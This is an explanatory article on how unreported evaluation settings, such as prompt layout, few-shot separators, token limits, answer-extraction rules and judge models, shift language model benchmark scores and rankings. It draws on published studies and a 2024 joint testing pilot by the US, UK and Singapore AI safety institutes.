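# Unreported evaluation settings in published language model results

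## What an evaluation configuration is and how it enters a score

Most public claims about what a language model can do, or how safely it behaves, rest on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually with reference answers. The score is usually a percentage, such as the share of problems the model solved or of harmful requests it complied with. Developers publish scores in the model report (also called a model card or system card) that accompanies a new model, researchers publish them in papers, and leaderboards rank models by them.

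A score depends on the model, the test questions and how the evaluator ran the test. The evaluator chooses the wording of the prompt, decides whether to show the model solved examples first, sets a maximum response length and writes the rule that finds the answer in the model's text. An *evaluation configuration* is the set of all such choices, meaning everything apart from the model and the test questions that can change a score. Each choice is a *setting*. If a publication leaves settings out, a reader who sees 84% for one model and 79% for another cannot tell how much of the 5-percentage-point difference comes from the models. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on draft guidance. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

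### One question through a run

GSM8K is a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems, with 1,319 questions in its test set. It is easy for current models, but its simplicity makes it useful for showing each place where a setting can affect a score. In one question, which the documentation for the evaluation tool EvalScope uses as a sample, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She keeps three for one purpose and four for another, then sells the rest at $2 each. The model must work out how much she earns per day. The reference answer is just the number "18".

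The evaluator first turns this item into a prompt using a template, a piece of text with a gap for the question. EvalScope's template adds a request to reason step by step and to put the final answer in a box. Another evaluator might print "Question:" before the gap and "Answer:" after it, on separate lines or on one line with a pair of vertical bars between them. The layout of the prompt is called the *prompt format*. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that changing the format can change accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. Even simple tests have no standard template. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares the templates that four popular software libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. All four differ, and only two ask the model to think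 step by step.

The evaluator may put some solved questions, called *few-shot examples*, before the real one. A prompt without any is *zero-shot*. A few-shot prompt usually starts with an instruction, continues with the examples, each in the same template with its answer filled in, and ends with Janet's question and a blank for the answer. The number, choice, and order of the examples are all settings. For GSM8K, the examples normally include the working as well as the result, so that the model writes out its own working before it answers. This is commonly called chain-of-thought prompting.

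The *harness* is the software that builds the prompts, calls the model, extracts the answers and computes the score. A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The *temperature*, one of two important numbers the harness sends with the prompt, controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, the model in principle always chooses the most probable token. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its *Best Practice* (2026) that the same prompt can still give different outputs in practice, for instance because the provider's servers process requests in batches. Epoch AI's four libraries have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

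The other number is the *token limit*, the maximum response length the harness allows. If the limit is too low, the response breaks off before Janet's earnings appear and the item counts as wrong. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on all of GSM8K and changed only this limit. At 256 tokens, the limit cut off 59.2% of the responses and the score was 51.55%. At 1,024 tokens, it cut off 0.2% and the score was 93.18%.

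Suppose the model does finish its response. It calculates that nine eggs remain, multiplies by two, states that Janet earns $18 a day, and adds that this makes $126 a week. The harness needs a rule for *answer extraction* to find the correct answer, 18, in this text. A rule that takes the last number returns 126. A rule that takes the number after a special marker returns nothing if the model never wrote the marker. Both count a correct solution as an error, and the effect can be large. Verma scored one saved set of responses with three such rules and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%.

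The next step is to mark the response. For GSM8K, this means comparing it with the reference answer, though someone still has to decide whether "$18" and "18.00" match "18". Many safety tests have no reference answer, so the evaluator often uses a *judge*, a second language model that marks the response according to its own prompt. The judge and its prompt are then part of the configuration too. Finally, the harness gives each correct answer a 1 and each wrong one a 0 and takes the average. If the model gets several attempts at each question, the evaluator can count the mean result, the majority answer, or a success on any attempt.

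The network's guidance sorts these choices into task settings (how items reach the model), inference settings (how the model generates its output) and scoring settings. Tests of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, involve additional settings. An agent works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds back the results. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

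### The score as a function of three things

It helps to have a notation. Let S(M, B, c) be the score of model M on benchmark B under configuration c; Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, write it almost the same way. M is one *model snapshot*, a fixed and dated version, because a product name may point to several versions over time. If B has n questions q₁, …, qₙ with reference answers a₁, …, aₙ, and each question gets one attempt, then

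S(M, B, c) = (1/n) · Σᵢ mark_c( extract_c( M_c( prompt_c(qᵢ) ) ), aᵢ )

This expression, read from the inside out, follows the steps of the run just described, and the configuration enters at each step. The template and examples turn qᵢ into a prompt, the model responds under the chosen temperature and token limit, the extraction rule pulls out an answer, and the marking rule returns 1 or 0.

The *spread* of a model on a benchmark is its highest score minus its lowest across a stated set C of configurations:

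spread(M, B, C) = max S(M, B, c) − min S(M, B, c), for c in C

Sclar and colleagues introduced the measure for prompt formats, but it applies to any other setting. The spread depends on which configurations are in the set C. Adding configurations to C can never reduce the spread, which is why Sclar and colleagues treat the figures they got from ten formats per task as lower bounds.

Now take an ordinary results table, with models down the side, benchmarks along the top and a number in each cell. It supplies M, B and S and leaves c blank. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, criticise this flat triple of model, benchmark and score, and point out that often even B is loose: a score for GPT-5 "on MATH" turned out to refer to one part of a 500-question version, as run by one particular outside organisation. The trouble with the blank shows up when a reader subtracts one cell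 from another. Suppose model M₁ got its score under c₁ and model M₂ under c₂. Then

S(M₁, B, c₁) − S(M₂, B, c₂) = [S(M₁, B, c₁) − S(M₂, B, c₁)] + [S(M₂, B, c₁) − S(M₂, B, c₂)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models under one configuration, which is what the reader wanted to know. The second is the difference between configurations for one model. With c₁ and c₂ both unknown, we can say only that the second bracket lies within the spread of M₂'s scores over the configurations the two evaluators might plausibly have used.

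Published results often specify only part of c. Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details*, which covers the Llama 3.1 models of 2024, states that the GSM8K prompt had eight examples with chain-of-thought reasoning and that the limit was 1,024 tokens. This is more than many tables give, but the entry omits the temperature and the extraction rule, though Meta released data from the runs separately. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user got 76.95 for the smallest of these models, where Meta had reported 84.5. Another participant reran the evaluation with a public harness and five examples, got 82.3 or 79.7 depending on the extraction rule, and attributed the remaining gap to the prompt's style and the number of examples.

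### Sampling error and rank correlation

*Sampling error* is the part of a score that depends on which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and it would exist even if everyone used the same configuration. Its usual size, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent questions and a true success rate p. At p = 80%, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points on GSM8K's 1,319 questions and 2.8 points on GPQA-Diamond's 198.

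*Rank correlation* measures how closely two configurations agree on the order of the same models. One common version, Kendall's tau, takes the number of model pairs that both configurations put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

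Scores can have a large spread across configurations while rank correlation stays high. If a stricter extraction rule takes ten points off every model's score, each model has a spread of ten points, but the ranking stays the same. A small spread can change the ranking if the models' scores are close together. Sampling error also makes the ranking of closely scored models unreliable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers ranked eight model variants on a small set of prompts, checked their own ranking, and found that the full order did not hold up.

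### The 2024 pilot

The clearest example of a configuration affecting a score comes from three government bodies that were trying to get the same result. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. Their technical staff met weekly and recorded their choices of settings as they went. The institutes acknowledged that the benchmarks were old and probably too easy, but they wanted to learn about joint testing, not about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the outcome in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

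| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 | 4 examples, no step-by-step reasoning, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, no step-by-step reasoning, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, prescriptive instructions |

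On GSM8K, all three institutes used eight examples and chain-of-thought reasoning, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. A published table would have given all three results the same label, such as "8-shot, CoT", yet they differed by more than 5 points. Sampling error cannot explain this gap, because the ± figures in the table are around half a point, which matches one standard error on 1,319 questions. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to output parsing (called answer extraction here) and to the token limits on the model's reasoning. After they fixed the code, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2. If Singapore ran the whole test set, the marks changed on about 83 questions with no change to the model.

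The published account gives a figure from before the debugging only for Singapore, and it does not divide the 6.3 points between parsing and token limits. A gap of 1.6 points remained between the US and the UK. If their results are treated as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8, so chance could explain the gap, but not easily. The UK's different examples may also have contributed, since the two institutes with identical examples ended up 0.2 points apart while the UK stayed lower, but nobody tested this.

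SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which the passage does not answer some of the questions, so a model can fail by making up an answer. It is scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is in the reference answer) and recall (how much of the reference answer the model gave). On this test the institutes deliberately used different prompts to see how the results would change, and the scores ran from 73.3 to 82.7, a spread of 9.4 points. The US institute spent extra time optimising its prompt. It changed the instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so the comparison with the UK cannot show which change helped. The spread did not come from a bug this time, and there was no single figure that all three institutes should have reached. One of the network's responses was to report a range of results across prompting strategies. Its later joint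 exercises used harder material. The third, which the European Commission described in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), tested agents.

### Effect, omission and bad choice

Discussions of evaluation settings often conflate three complaints: that a setting affects the score, that a publication does not report it, and that the evaluator chose it badly. Each can be true without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

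How much a setting affects the score depends on the model and the test, and a large effect doesn't mean the evaluator did anything wrong. The SQuAD prompts had a large effect, but the institutes chose them deliberately and disclosed them. Other settings can have little effect. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got averages from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant with only 198 questions, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Epoch AI thinks the prompt now makes little difference for reasoning models on simple benchmarks like this one, but a much larger difference on agentic benchmarks.

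Failing to report an evaluation setting is a fault in the publication and does harm even if the setting was sensible. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a reported score of 65% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It suspected that different settings caused the gap but could not find the exact source, because published scores often omit the prompt and temperature. Both evaluators may have made good choices, but there was no way to check.

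A bad choice of settings spoils a measurement even when the paper reports every setting. Verma ran one model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, under four configurations. Three scored between 75.20% and 77.20%. The fourth scored 21.10%, about what guessing would give, because the harness looked for the answer letter at the very start of the response and the prompt format did not reliably put it there. The spread is 56.10 points across all four configurations and 2.00 points across the three that worked, so the larger figure mostly reflects the faulty setup rather than the model's sensitivity to settings. A large spread in the literature may likewise come from one broken configuration, or it may come from ordinary differences of practice.

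In the GSM8K half of the pilot, parsing and token limits affected the score, but the shared description of the test ("eight examples, step-by-step reasoning") did not include them, and at least one institute got them wrong. Disclosing these settings would not by itself have changed the score of 89.9, but it might have helped an attentive reader see why the score was low.

Whether a choice is bad also depends on what the score is for. Under the network's 2026 guidance, evaluators should always mark responses by the same criteria, but they don't always have to use the same prompt. An evaluator who wants to find out how much a model is capable of has to put some effort into *elicitation*, which means drawing out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, reasoning time or repeated attempts. Using a prompt that suits one model may lead the evaluator to badly underestimate another. Two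 evaluators can therefore disagree about whether to hold the prompt fixed and both be right, if they want to know different things.

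## Prompt format, wording and few-shot examples

Layout is the easiest part of a prompt to study, because hardly anyone would argue that a colon or a line break changes a question's meaning. If the score changes when only the layout does, the difference cannot be due to the difficulty of the questions.

### Searching formats that mean the same

To measure the effect of layout alone, Sclar and colleagues defined which formats are equivalent in meaning using a grammar, a small set of rules that generates formats. Its basic unit is a field, made up of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a gap for the text. One rule joins fields with a spacer, such as a line break or a pair of vertical bars. Another numbers the answer options, as in (A), [A] or [I]. Two formats are equivalent if the same rules produce them and their descriptors are the same words, so only separators,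 spacers, capitalization and numbering can differ. "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …" but not to "Text: … Reply: …". Further restrictions exclude layouts that nobody would write by hand.

Even this grammar produces hundreds of formats for a task, and running all of them on a full test set requires many model calls. FormatSpread, a search program by Sclar and colleagues, looks for the best and worst formats without testing every one thoroughly. It treats the search as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which the aim is to find the best of several options in few trials. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy. In each round it draws one value from every distribution, tries the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions and updates that format's distribution with the results. Good formats soon get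 most of the questions. The program uses half its budget to find the highest score and the other half to find the lowest in the same way. With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, the estimated spread came within 1 percentage point of the true one, compared with 4 points when the questions were divided evenly among the formats.

Sclar and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023, so their results are now dated. They used 53 classification tasks and kept the few-shot examples fixed. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. For GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats gave a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, and the spread was at least 14.8 points on a quarter of the tasks. On a typical task, the format moved the score by about as much as a reader might take for a real difference between models. The effect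 persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions).

It was hard to predict which formats would work well. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Sclar and colleagues also tested chains of three formats, each differing from the last by one small edit, to see whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did so about a third of the time, which is what a random order would give.

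A prompt format that suited one model often did not suit another. Sclar and colleagues took cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points, and then changed the format. After the change, the other model led by at least 2 points with a probability of 14%, and in 76% of these reversals both results were statistically significant. This weakens the common remedy of testing every model with the same prompt. In the earlier notation, setting c₁ = c₂ removes the second bracket, the difference between configurations. But the first bracket, the difference between the models, still applies only to c₁. It may be larger, smaller or negative under another format with the same meaning.

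### The same two models in JSON and Markdown

Sclar and colleagues changed punctuation and spacing. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) covers bigger changes to the layout. It tested four versions of OpenAI's models on the same content written in plain text, in Markdown (which marks headings and lists with symbols), and in YAML and JSON (two formats for structured data). On MMLU, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did best in JSON and worst in Markdown, while GPT-4-1106, a preview version of GPT-4, did best in Markdown and worst in JSON.

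| Prompt format | GPT-3.5, % correct | GPT-4-1106, % correct | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 59.7 | 73.9 | 14.2 |
| Markdown | 50.0 | 81.2 | 31.2 |

The gap between the models more than doubles, although the models and the questions are the same in both rows. Switching from JSON to Markdown lowers GPT-3.5's score by 9.7 points and raises GPT-4-1106's by 7.3, which widens the gap by 17 points. If each model is given its own best format, the gap is 21.5 points. All three gaps are defensible measures of how much better the newer model was. GPT-4-1106 scores higher in every case, so readers can ignore the format if they only want to know which model is better, but not if they want to know how fast models are improving.

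He et al. also checked whether formats that work well for one model work well for others. For each model, they listed the formats that were statistically tied for best. They then compared pairs of models by dividing the number of formats on both lists by the number on at least one. Between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series, the result was often below 0.2. With four formats on a single benchmark, any value below 0.25 means that the two lists share no formats. Two versions of GPT-3.5 that differed in context length scored above 0.7.

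Prompt format affected the two versions of GPT-4 very differently. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, GPT-4-1106 scored between 82.9 and 86.6 across the formats, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older version, GPT-4-32k, scored 76.2 in plain text and 22.0 in JSON. A table that labels both versions "GPT-4" and leaves out the format could therefore report a score as low as 22.0 or as high as 86.6.

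### Wording and the place of the instruction

It is harder to tell whether two prompts mean the same thing when their wording differs. For *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues had language models write nine rewordings of each of 11,469 trivia questions. One original asks which American actor and comedian, known for playing Newman in *Seinfeld*, also stars in *The Exes*. Llama 3.1 correctly answered Wayne Knight. When asked for "the name of the American actor who played Newman", it answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star". That is a fair example of sensitivity, since both questions ask for the same thing. Another pair is less convincing. The original asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the rewording asks at which "geographical location". The reference answer is Khartoum, but a reasonable answer to the second question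 need not be a city. Some of the sensitivity reported in paraphrase studies may come from rewordings that change what the question means.

Moving an instruction avoids this problem because its meaning stays the same. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested this with five small open models on AG News, where the model sorts news items by topic, and SST-2, where it separates positive film reviews from negative ones. Three of their prompts kept the instruction next to the text. A fourth put the instruction and the list of labels before the text and asked for the answer after it. The fourth lowered every model's accuracy on both tests, by 6.1 to 47.1 points. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% on AG News, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. On two reasoning tests, the same change moved scores by about 6 points at most. Karmakar and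 Chatterjee suggest that it may be unclear whether a lone sentence should be classified or continued, while a longer question makes the task clear by itself. They did not test this explanation. Both positions are natural and occur in published harnesses, but evaluators almost never report which one they used.

### Few-shot examples

Developers' tables often give the number of few-shot examples ("5-shot") but not which ones they were, their order or what separated them.

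The number of examples in a prompt seems to matter less than it used to for strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that zero-shot prompts did as well as or better than prompts with worked examples in most settings. Its explanation is that examples mainly show the model what form an answer should take, which a strong model no longer needs. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in text classification. Going from no examples to four typically raised GPT-5.2's scores by 1% to 3%, for instance from 86.69 to 88.06 on AG News. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, though the examples lowered its score on a test of sorting questions by type.

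Much of the evidence on the choice and order of examples is older, and *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews it. Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that reordering the same examples could change accuracy substantially, and that the best order for one model often failed for another. In the same year, Min and colleagues found that examples helped even when their content was irrelevant to the task, which fits the idea that examples mainly show models what form the answer should take. Bertsch and colleagues reported in 2024 that order matters much less once a prompt contains hundreds of examples, but benchmark prompts usually contain far fewer.

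Su and colleagues themselves studied the character that separates one example from the next. They left the questions, the examples and everything else in the prompt unchanged and tried 30 separators, all of them punctuation marks, symbols or a line break. The software was the harness behind a well-known public leaderboard of open models. The spreads on MMLU were large:

| Model | Highest score (separator) | Lowest score (separator) | Spread, points |
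|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 45.6 |

Su and colleagues could make any of the open models they compared rank first by choosing the character that separated the examples in the prompt. Larger size did not help much, since Llama-3.1-70B's score still varied by 16 points depending on the separator. Scores improved when the prompt named the separator. On a test of common-sense questions, adding one line that did this raised the 70B model's average over all separators from 52.2% to 77.8%.

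These spreads are wider than the differences a reader is likely to meet in practice. GPT-4o averaged 69.3 over the 30 separators. Its low of 33.0, with a question mark as the separator, is four standard deviations below that average, and few evaluators would choose a question mark. The spread also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it was 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.6 for Llama-3.1-70B. Still, a line break and an ampersand are both plausible separators, and Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU scores with the two differ by 18 points.

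### Whether prompt sensitivity is fading

Most of the models discussed so far are old or small, and papers from 2026 still report large spreads mainly because they test the same kinds of model. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) put questions from seven tasks into five "wrappers", including plain text, strict JSON and a template that prompts the model to reason before answering, and collected 140,000 responses. Averaged over the tasks, the spread was 76.3 points for Phi-4, 55.4 for Gemma-2-9B, 22.1 for Mistral-7B and 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Most of the loss came from answers the scoring program could not read. Mehta also limited each response to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning before the answer.

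In Mehta's study the largest model had by far the steadiest scores, but four models are too few to show that size is the reason. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested whether size correlated with the spread in scores across ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The correlation ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 over five benchmarks and was never statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate one.

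Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, argues that the spread misses much of the problem. Suppose one template makes a model right on the first half of a test and wrong on the second, and another template does the reverse. Both score 50% and the spread is zero, yet every answer depends on the template. Sadrieh measures this with an interaction fraction,

ρ = 1 − (span over the whole dataset) / (span per example),

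where a span is the distance between the best and the worst template. If the same template is best for every question, the two spans are equal and ρ is 0. In the case just described, ρ is 1. For four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which Sadrieh had trained further on instructions, the average over 11 datasets was 54%. It was lower in the larger models, falling from 65.6% to 40.5% between the two Qwen3 models and from 56.8% to 53.4% between the two Llama models.

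The best argument against all these figures is that they reflect the scoring method more than the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the results first with the usual rigid methods, then with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decided whether each response meant the same as the reference answer. The rigid methods compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options on multiple-choice tests, and use a program to extract the answer and match it against the reference on open questions. On ARC-Challenge, switching to the judge cut the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates from 28 points to 0.5. The average rank correlation between templates, for the four open models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the rigid method already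 recognised equivalent expressions, the judge made almost no difference.

This objection also applies to the 2023 results. Sclar and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 by checking whether the response began with the expected answer, and scored the LLaMA-2 models by comparing the probabilities of the options. Hua and colleagues criticise both kinds of method. The 76-point spread therefore reflects both LLaMA-2-13B and the scoring method, and nobody knows how much of it would remain with a better method.

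The choice of template still mattered when the judge scored the answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the rank correlation among the same four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues report a higher figure of 0.90, but it includes three stronger commercial models, and adding models with clearly higher scores makes any ranking look more stable. They also had people mark a sample of Gemma-2's answers, and only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. This fits Sadrieh's argument that the average can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues are probably right about average scores on easy tests, but less so about rankings of similar models on hard ones.

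There is direct evidence that stronger models' scores are stable across prompts. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. One simply asked for the answer, another cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the last allowed only a single letter in reply. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Scores this close to 100% could not rise much, but a worse prompt could still have lowered them substantially. Two small models that scored around 60% also varied by at most 1.5 points. One of them had ranged from 53.2% to 70.1% on a shorter test of 77 questions, but that spread was probably sampling error, since it disappeared on the larger set.

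The other small model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also appears in Karmakar and Chatterjee's study, where it has the largest spread, at 92 points on SST-2 and 57 on ARC-Challenge. The tasks differ, but a simpler reason may be that Karmakar and Chatterjee limited most answers to 32 tokens, and this model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Two studies of models that read images had more mixed results. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) compared models' decisions under four equivalent prompts. In the harder of its two settings, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 for agreement and GPT-5 scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect, while weaker open models changed their decisions substantially. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on eye-test charts with two prompts. Claude named the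 same direction under both prompts on every chart. Grok did so on 42% of charts in fast mode and all of them in thinking mode, while Gemini did so on 75% in fast mode and 50% in thinking mode. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, since Grok in fast mode gave different operators the same answer only 50% of the time with an identical prompt.

Researchers have done little testing of prompt sensitivity on frontier models. The large experiments on format use open models of up to 72 billion parameters, most of them from 2024, and the strongest commercial model in the separator study is GPT-4o. Tests of newer commercial models compare only two to four prompts, which is enough to show that a typical rewording does little harm but too few to find a rare prompt that does serious harm.

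*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a large prompt effect that was found by accident. The paper compares language models with a rule engine built by its authors, partly on LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks. In one task, the model decides whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard few-shot prompt, GPT-5.4 got 53.9% of 154 cases right, because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. With a simpler zero-shot prompt, it got 92.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.8% with the few-shot prompt, so the two models are 43 points apart on that prompt but only 4 points apart if each is scored on the best prompt tried on it. GPT-5.4 also did badly on four other classification tasks with few-shot prompts, but the authors did not retest those. They warn against treating GPT-5.4's low scores as a measure of what it can do, even though those scores make their own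 rule engine look better.

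## How answers are extracted and scored

The evaluator has to turn the model's output into a score. For closed questions, which have a known right answer, the three main methods are to compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, to search the generated text for a pattern, and to use a second model to extract the answer.

### Comparing the probabilities of the options

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an evaluator can mark a multiple-choice question without letting the model write anything. Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest year, and the options are (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, distinguish three versions of the method:

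- *Symbol scoring* shows the model the question with all four options and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.
- *Hybrid scoring* uses the same prompt but compares the option texts, "Venus", "Mercury" and so on.
- *Cloze scoring* also compares the option texts, but the model sees only the question and never the list of options.

For an option text made of the tokens t₁, …, tₖ, the quantity to compare is

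(1/k) · Σᵢ log P( tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ )

Dividing by k corrects for length. Without it, longer options would tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the option's probability by another number below 1.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested 11 open models from 2023, so the scores are out of date. On MMLU, Yi-34B got 73.4% with symbol scoring, 59.5% with hybrid scoring and 49.3% with cloze scoring. Its lead over Llama-2-7b shrank from 31.6 points with symbol scoring to 8.5 with cloze scoring. Of the 55 pairs of models, 13 changed order between these two methods (a Kendall's tau of 0.53), and Yi-6B fell from third place to eighth. Symbol scoring was the usual method for MMLU and cloze scoring for ARC-Challenge, so a leaderboard that followed both conventions showed scores from two different methods side by side.

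Symbol scoring is also affected by a model's bias toward particular letters. Llama-2-7b's score rose from 41.8% to 66.4% when Alzahrani and colleagues moved every right answer to position A, and fell to 23.4% when they moved every right answer to D.

No fixed correction can convert scores from one method to another. The mismatch between prompt format and scoring rule that produced Verma's near-chance MMLU score lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 56 points, but the same comparison gave a gap of 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B.

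Evaluators of recent models mostly let the model write, since a reasoning model works through the problem before it gives a letter. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) reports that 36 open models averaged 39.9% on MMLU when scored from probabilities and 62.0% when they could reason in writing first. MMLU scores from 2023 and 2026 may therefore reflect different methods as well as different models.

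### Searching the generated text

A model that responds in free text can put its answer anywhere in the response. Suppose it responds to the planet question with "People often think the answer is A, since Venus is so hot. But Mercury orbits in 88 days, so I choose (B). Mars, option C, needs almost two years." A rule that looks for "answer is" followed by a letter returns A, and a rule that takes the last standalone capital letter returns C, so the response would be scored as wrong under either rule. A rule that looks for a letter in parentheses returns B, which is the model's choice and the correct answer.

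*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares five answer-extraction rules on five open reasoning models. "Strict match" accepts only a few fixed phrases, such as "The answer is". "Flexible extract" looks for a letter in parentheses near the end. "Instructed format" adds a request for a particular answer field to the prompt, then searches for that field. "Answer is correct" extends strict match to many more phrasings, and "last extract" takes the last single capital letter. The table gives accuracy for four of the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more options per question.

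| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict match | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Flexible extract | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 38.0 |
| Instructed format | 52.6 | 59.5 | 45.8 | 38.7 |
| Answer is correct | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 37.6 |
| Last extract | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 42.2 |

Qwen3-32B's score varies by 53 points depending on the extraction rule. The best model in the table also depends on the rule, and can be Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B or, narrowly, Qwen3-8B. The range is wider than it would be in careful practice, partly because Jo and colleagues had designed the rules for the original MMLU, and the rule built into the harness for MMLU-Pro gave Qwen3-32B 72.1%. "Instructed format" also changes the prompt, so the scores in its row reflect changes in both the extraction and the model's output.

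The extraction rule that gives the highest score depends on the model as well as the test. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 93.5% with "instructed format", the highest of the rules tried, and 3.3% with strict match. R1-Llama-8B scored higher with "flexible extract" (69.2%) than with "instructed format" (54.8%).

Two evaluators can use the same extraction rules and still get different scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis published a score of 79.8% for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro. Jo and colleagues applied the company's extraction rules and got 63.0%. They suspect that the company's prompts were more detailed, and their own limit of 4,096 tokens may have contributed.

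### Parsing failures and matching errors

A pattern-matching scorer can go wrong at two points. In a *parsing failure*, the scorer finds no answer in the text. In a *matching error*, it finds one but compares it wrongly with the reference, for example by treating "2.00" and "2$" as different amounts.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured the two separately on 15 tasks. They asked each of their 36 models to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, then extracted the text after those words. For multiple-choice questions, that text had to match the reference exactly. They treated a large judge model's verdicts as the truth, and these agreed with human markers on 97.5% of 3,212 sampled responses. The table shows the difference between the pattern-based score and the judge-based score, in percentage points, and how many places the model moved in the ranking on average.

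| Model and type of task | Total error | From parsing | From matching | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
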